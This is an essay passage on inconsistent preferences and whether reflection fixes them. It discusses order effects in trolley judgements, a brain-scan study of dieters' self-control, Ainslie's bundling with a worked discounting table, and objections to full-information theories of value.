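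The order in which philosophers considered trolley cases also affected their judgements. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards.

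These results are compatible with the revision experiments, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not show individual philosophers their own conflicting answers. A philosopher who saw that she had chosen the certain programme in one wording and the gamble in the other would probably change one of her answers, even though her training didn't stop her from giving conflicting ones. The parent might likewise correct every inconsistency that her partner points out and still produce new ones at work, where nobody points them out.

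### Dieters in a scanner

People can change an answer on a screen in a few seconds, but their desires often continue after they have made up their minds. In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned the brains of 37 people who said they were dieting. The dieters rated foods for taste and healthiness, then chose between each food and one they had rated as neutral on both. Some often turned down food they found tasty but unhealthy, while others chose mainly by taste.

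In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much people wanted the food. This activity reflected both taste and healthiness in the dieters with more self-control, but only taste in the others. When the dieters with more self-control resisted tempting food, an area towards the side of the frontal lobes was also more active. Hare and colleagues concluded that this area makes healthiness count for more in the value signal.

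In an invented example, a doughnut scores 6 for taste and −5 for health. If the dieter gives health no weight, the total is 6 and she eats it. If she gives health one and a half times as much weight as taste, the total is 6 − 7.5 = −1.5 and she refuses. She still wants the doughnut, because its taste score is still 6.

Hare and colleagues sorted people by what they chose, so the scans alone can't show that the difference in brain activity caused the difference in self-control. But the researchers later found that people chose healthier food when cued to think about healthiness. A person can therefore change how much weight she gives to health by directing her attention, at least for as long as she remembers to do it.

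### Deciding several choices at once

Preferences that reverse over time need a different remedy. Foxall (2016), in *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, describes someone who reads the television listings at breakfast, resolves not to watch anything, and then spends the evening watching television. He discusses bundling, a solution proposed by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, in which a person treats today's choice as one of a series and decides the whole series together.

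The hyperbolic formula V = A/(1 + D), where V is the present value of an amount A received after D days, shows how this could work. Suppose someone can have £30 now or £100 in three days, and expects the same choice again in ten days and in twenty.

| Offer | Value now of taking £30 | Value now of waiting for £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 30/1 = 30.00 | 100/4 = 25.00 |
| In ten days | 30/11 = 2.73 | 100/14 = 7.14 |
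| In twenty days | 30/21 = 1.43 | 100/24 = 4.17 |
| All three | 34.16 | 36.31 |

If she considers only today's offer, she takes the £30. If she decides on all three offers together, she prefers to wait, by 36.3 to 34.2. If she decided on only two together, she would still prefer to take the money, by 32.7 to 32.1.

Bundling works only if she believes that today's choice will settle the later ones. Waiting today loses her 5 in present value, and waiting on the other two occasions gains her about 7.15. If today's choice will either decide the later ones or have no effect on them, she should wait only if the chance that it decides them is more than about 70%, since 0.7 × 7.15 is about 5. Thinking "just this once" undermines bundling because, if she can persuade herself that today is an exception, she is comparing 30 with 25 again.

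In 2003 Ainslie and John Monterosso found that rats chose larger, later amounts of sugar water more often when one choice determined a series of three rewards. This supports the arithmetic, because rats presumably don't make resolutions. But the experimenters had bundled the rewards for them. A person who bundles her own choices can rely only on her expectation that she will keep to her decision, and each lapse gives her a reason to expect another.

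Bundling makes her choices consistent, so she no longer loses money by changing her mind, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If someone tells her that today's offer is the last she will ever get, she still takes the £30. The rule may also be too rigid. If she has resolved never to leave work early, she may stay at her desk on an afternoon when her child needs her, because she fears that one exception will lead to others.

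### Whether reflection has one endpoint

Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would prefer if she had thought everything through and made no errors. Full-information theories in philosophy similarly define a person's good as what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts and vividly understood what each possible life would be like. If that process has only one possible result, a person who revises her preferences is finding out what she valued all along.

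Some revisions change what a person thinks she should have done without changing how much she cares about anything. The parent, for example, might cancel her presentation to look after her child, who seems to have a fever, and then learn that he had held the thermometer against a lamp. She would have gone to work if she had known.

Her preferences among the three jobs form a circle, even though she isn't missing any facts about the jobs. She can break the circle by reversing any one preference. For example, she could compare the jobs in pairs, keep her first two answers, and change the third to fit.

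| Her first two answers | What the third has to be | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A over C | A, B, C |
| B over C, C over A | B over A | B, C, A |
| C over A, A over B | C over B | C, A, B |

She starts with the same three preferences each time but ends up with a different favourite job. Each ranking is complete and transitive and keeps two of her original preferences. An experimenter who showed her that her preferences were circular would count any of the three rankings as a successful correction. Her new ranking would be coherent, but she would not have discovered it among her old preferences, because they supported the other two rankings just as well.

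In trolley cases, people who first consider pushing a man off a footbridge tend to judge pulling the lever more harshly than people who consider the lever first. If two people both want to treat the cases alike, one may condemn both actions and the other may accept both, because they heard about different cases first.

More information would not necessarily reconcile them. In the 1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised related objections to full-information theories. Sobel argued that comparing two lives fairly requires knowing what each is like from the inside, and that some experiences rule out others. Someone who has lived in a modern city can no longer experience the life of an Amish farmer who knows nothing of what the rest of society offers. One could imagine wiping her memory after each life and restoring everything at the end, but Sobel doubted that anyone in that strange condition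 would be a good judge.

Rosati added that how an experience strikes someone depends on her character. A shy person and an outgoing one may learn different things from the same party, so there may be no character that would let someone appreciate every life. And if learning everything would turn the parent into a very different person, it is unclear why she should defer to that person's wishes.

The order of experiences matters even over a couple of years. Suppose the parent spends a year leading a demanding project and then a year at home with her child. Home may feel like a relief after the project, and she may decide to put her family first. If she spends the year at home first, she may long for adult company, love the project and put work first. Either way, she has tried both lives and made no obvious mistake, and her final ranking may be consistent.

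Carlsmith's suspicion of "values on reflection" fits this case, and it is also hard to decide which changes count as reflection. Suppose the parent learns that a brilliant novel, containing no false statements, turns nearly all its readers into egoists who are glad they read it. She may now regard the book as a kind of brainwashing, but would regard it as an education if she had read it. If she asks what an idealized version of herself would say, she first has to decide whether that version has read the book. People's approval of a process of reflection afterward doesn't show that the process was good, since they would also approve of successful brainwashing.

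Even so, probably few of the routes that the parent's reflection could take would leave her indifferent to her child. If nearly all of them led her to value the same thing, it would be reasonable to say that she valued it already. Where the routes would lead her to value different things, reflection can still make her values coherent, but she will have partly chosen which values to hold.

### What would have to happen over years

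The revision experiments lasted a few hours at most and dealt mainly with sums of money that people might barely remember the next day. To find out whether people can remove inconsistencies among values that matter to them, researchers would have to follow them for years. They could ask several hundred parents to make realistic choices about work, money and time with their children, then show half of them where their choices conflict. The other half would spend the same amount of time discussing choices of theirs that don't conflict. After one year and again after five, the researchers would ask everyone new questions about the same trade-offs, without reminding them of their earlier answers.

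If the first group became more consistent than the second and stayed that way, reflection would have had a lasting effect. Researchers would then need to know whether those parents still cared about everything they had cared about before. A mother might be consistent after five years because she had decided how much progress at work was worth an evening at home, or because she had stopped caring about work. Researchers might not be able to tell which from her answers alone, so it would help to see whether she chose to work on an interesting project when it took no time from her family.

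Researchers could test whether reflection leads to a single set of values by varying the order in which parents discuss the conflicts. Half might begin with cases about a child's needs and half with cases about promises to colleagues, and everyone would eventually discuss all of them. If the groups still weighed children's needs and promises differently several years later, the order would have shaped their values. If the differences faded, reflection might have brought the groups together, but so might living in the same society and hearing the same opinions.

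Desires would need a separate test. Someone who has followed a rule for years, such as always waiting for the larger reward, could be offered a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, knowing that the offer will never come again and sets no precedent. If she takes the smaller reward, the rule has been restraining her old preference. If she waits and doesn't find it hard, the preference has probably changed.
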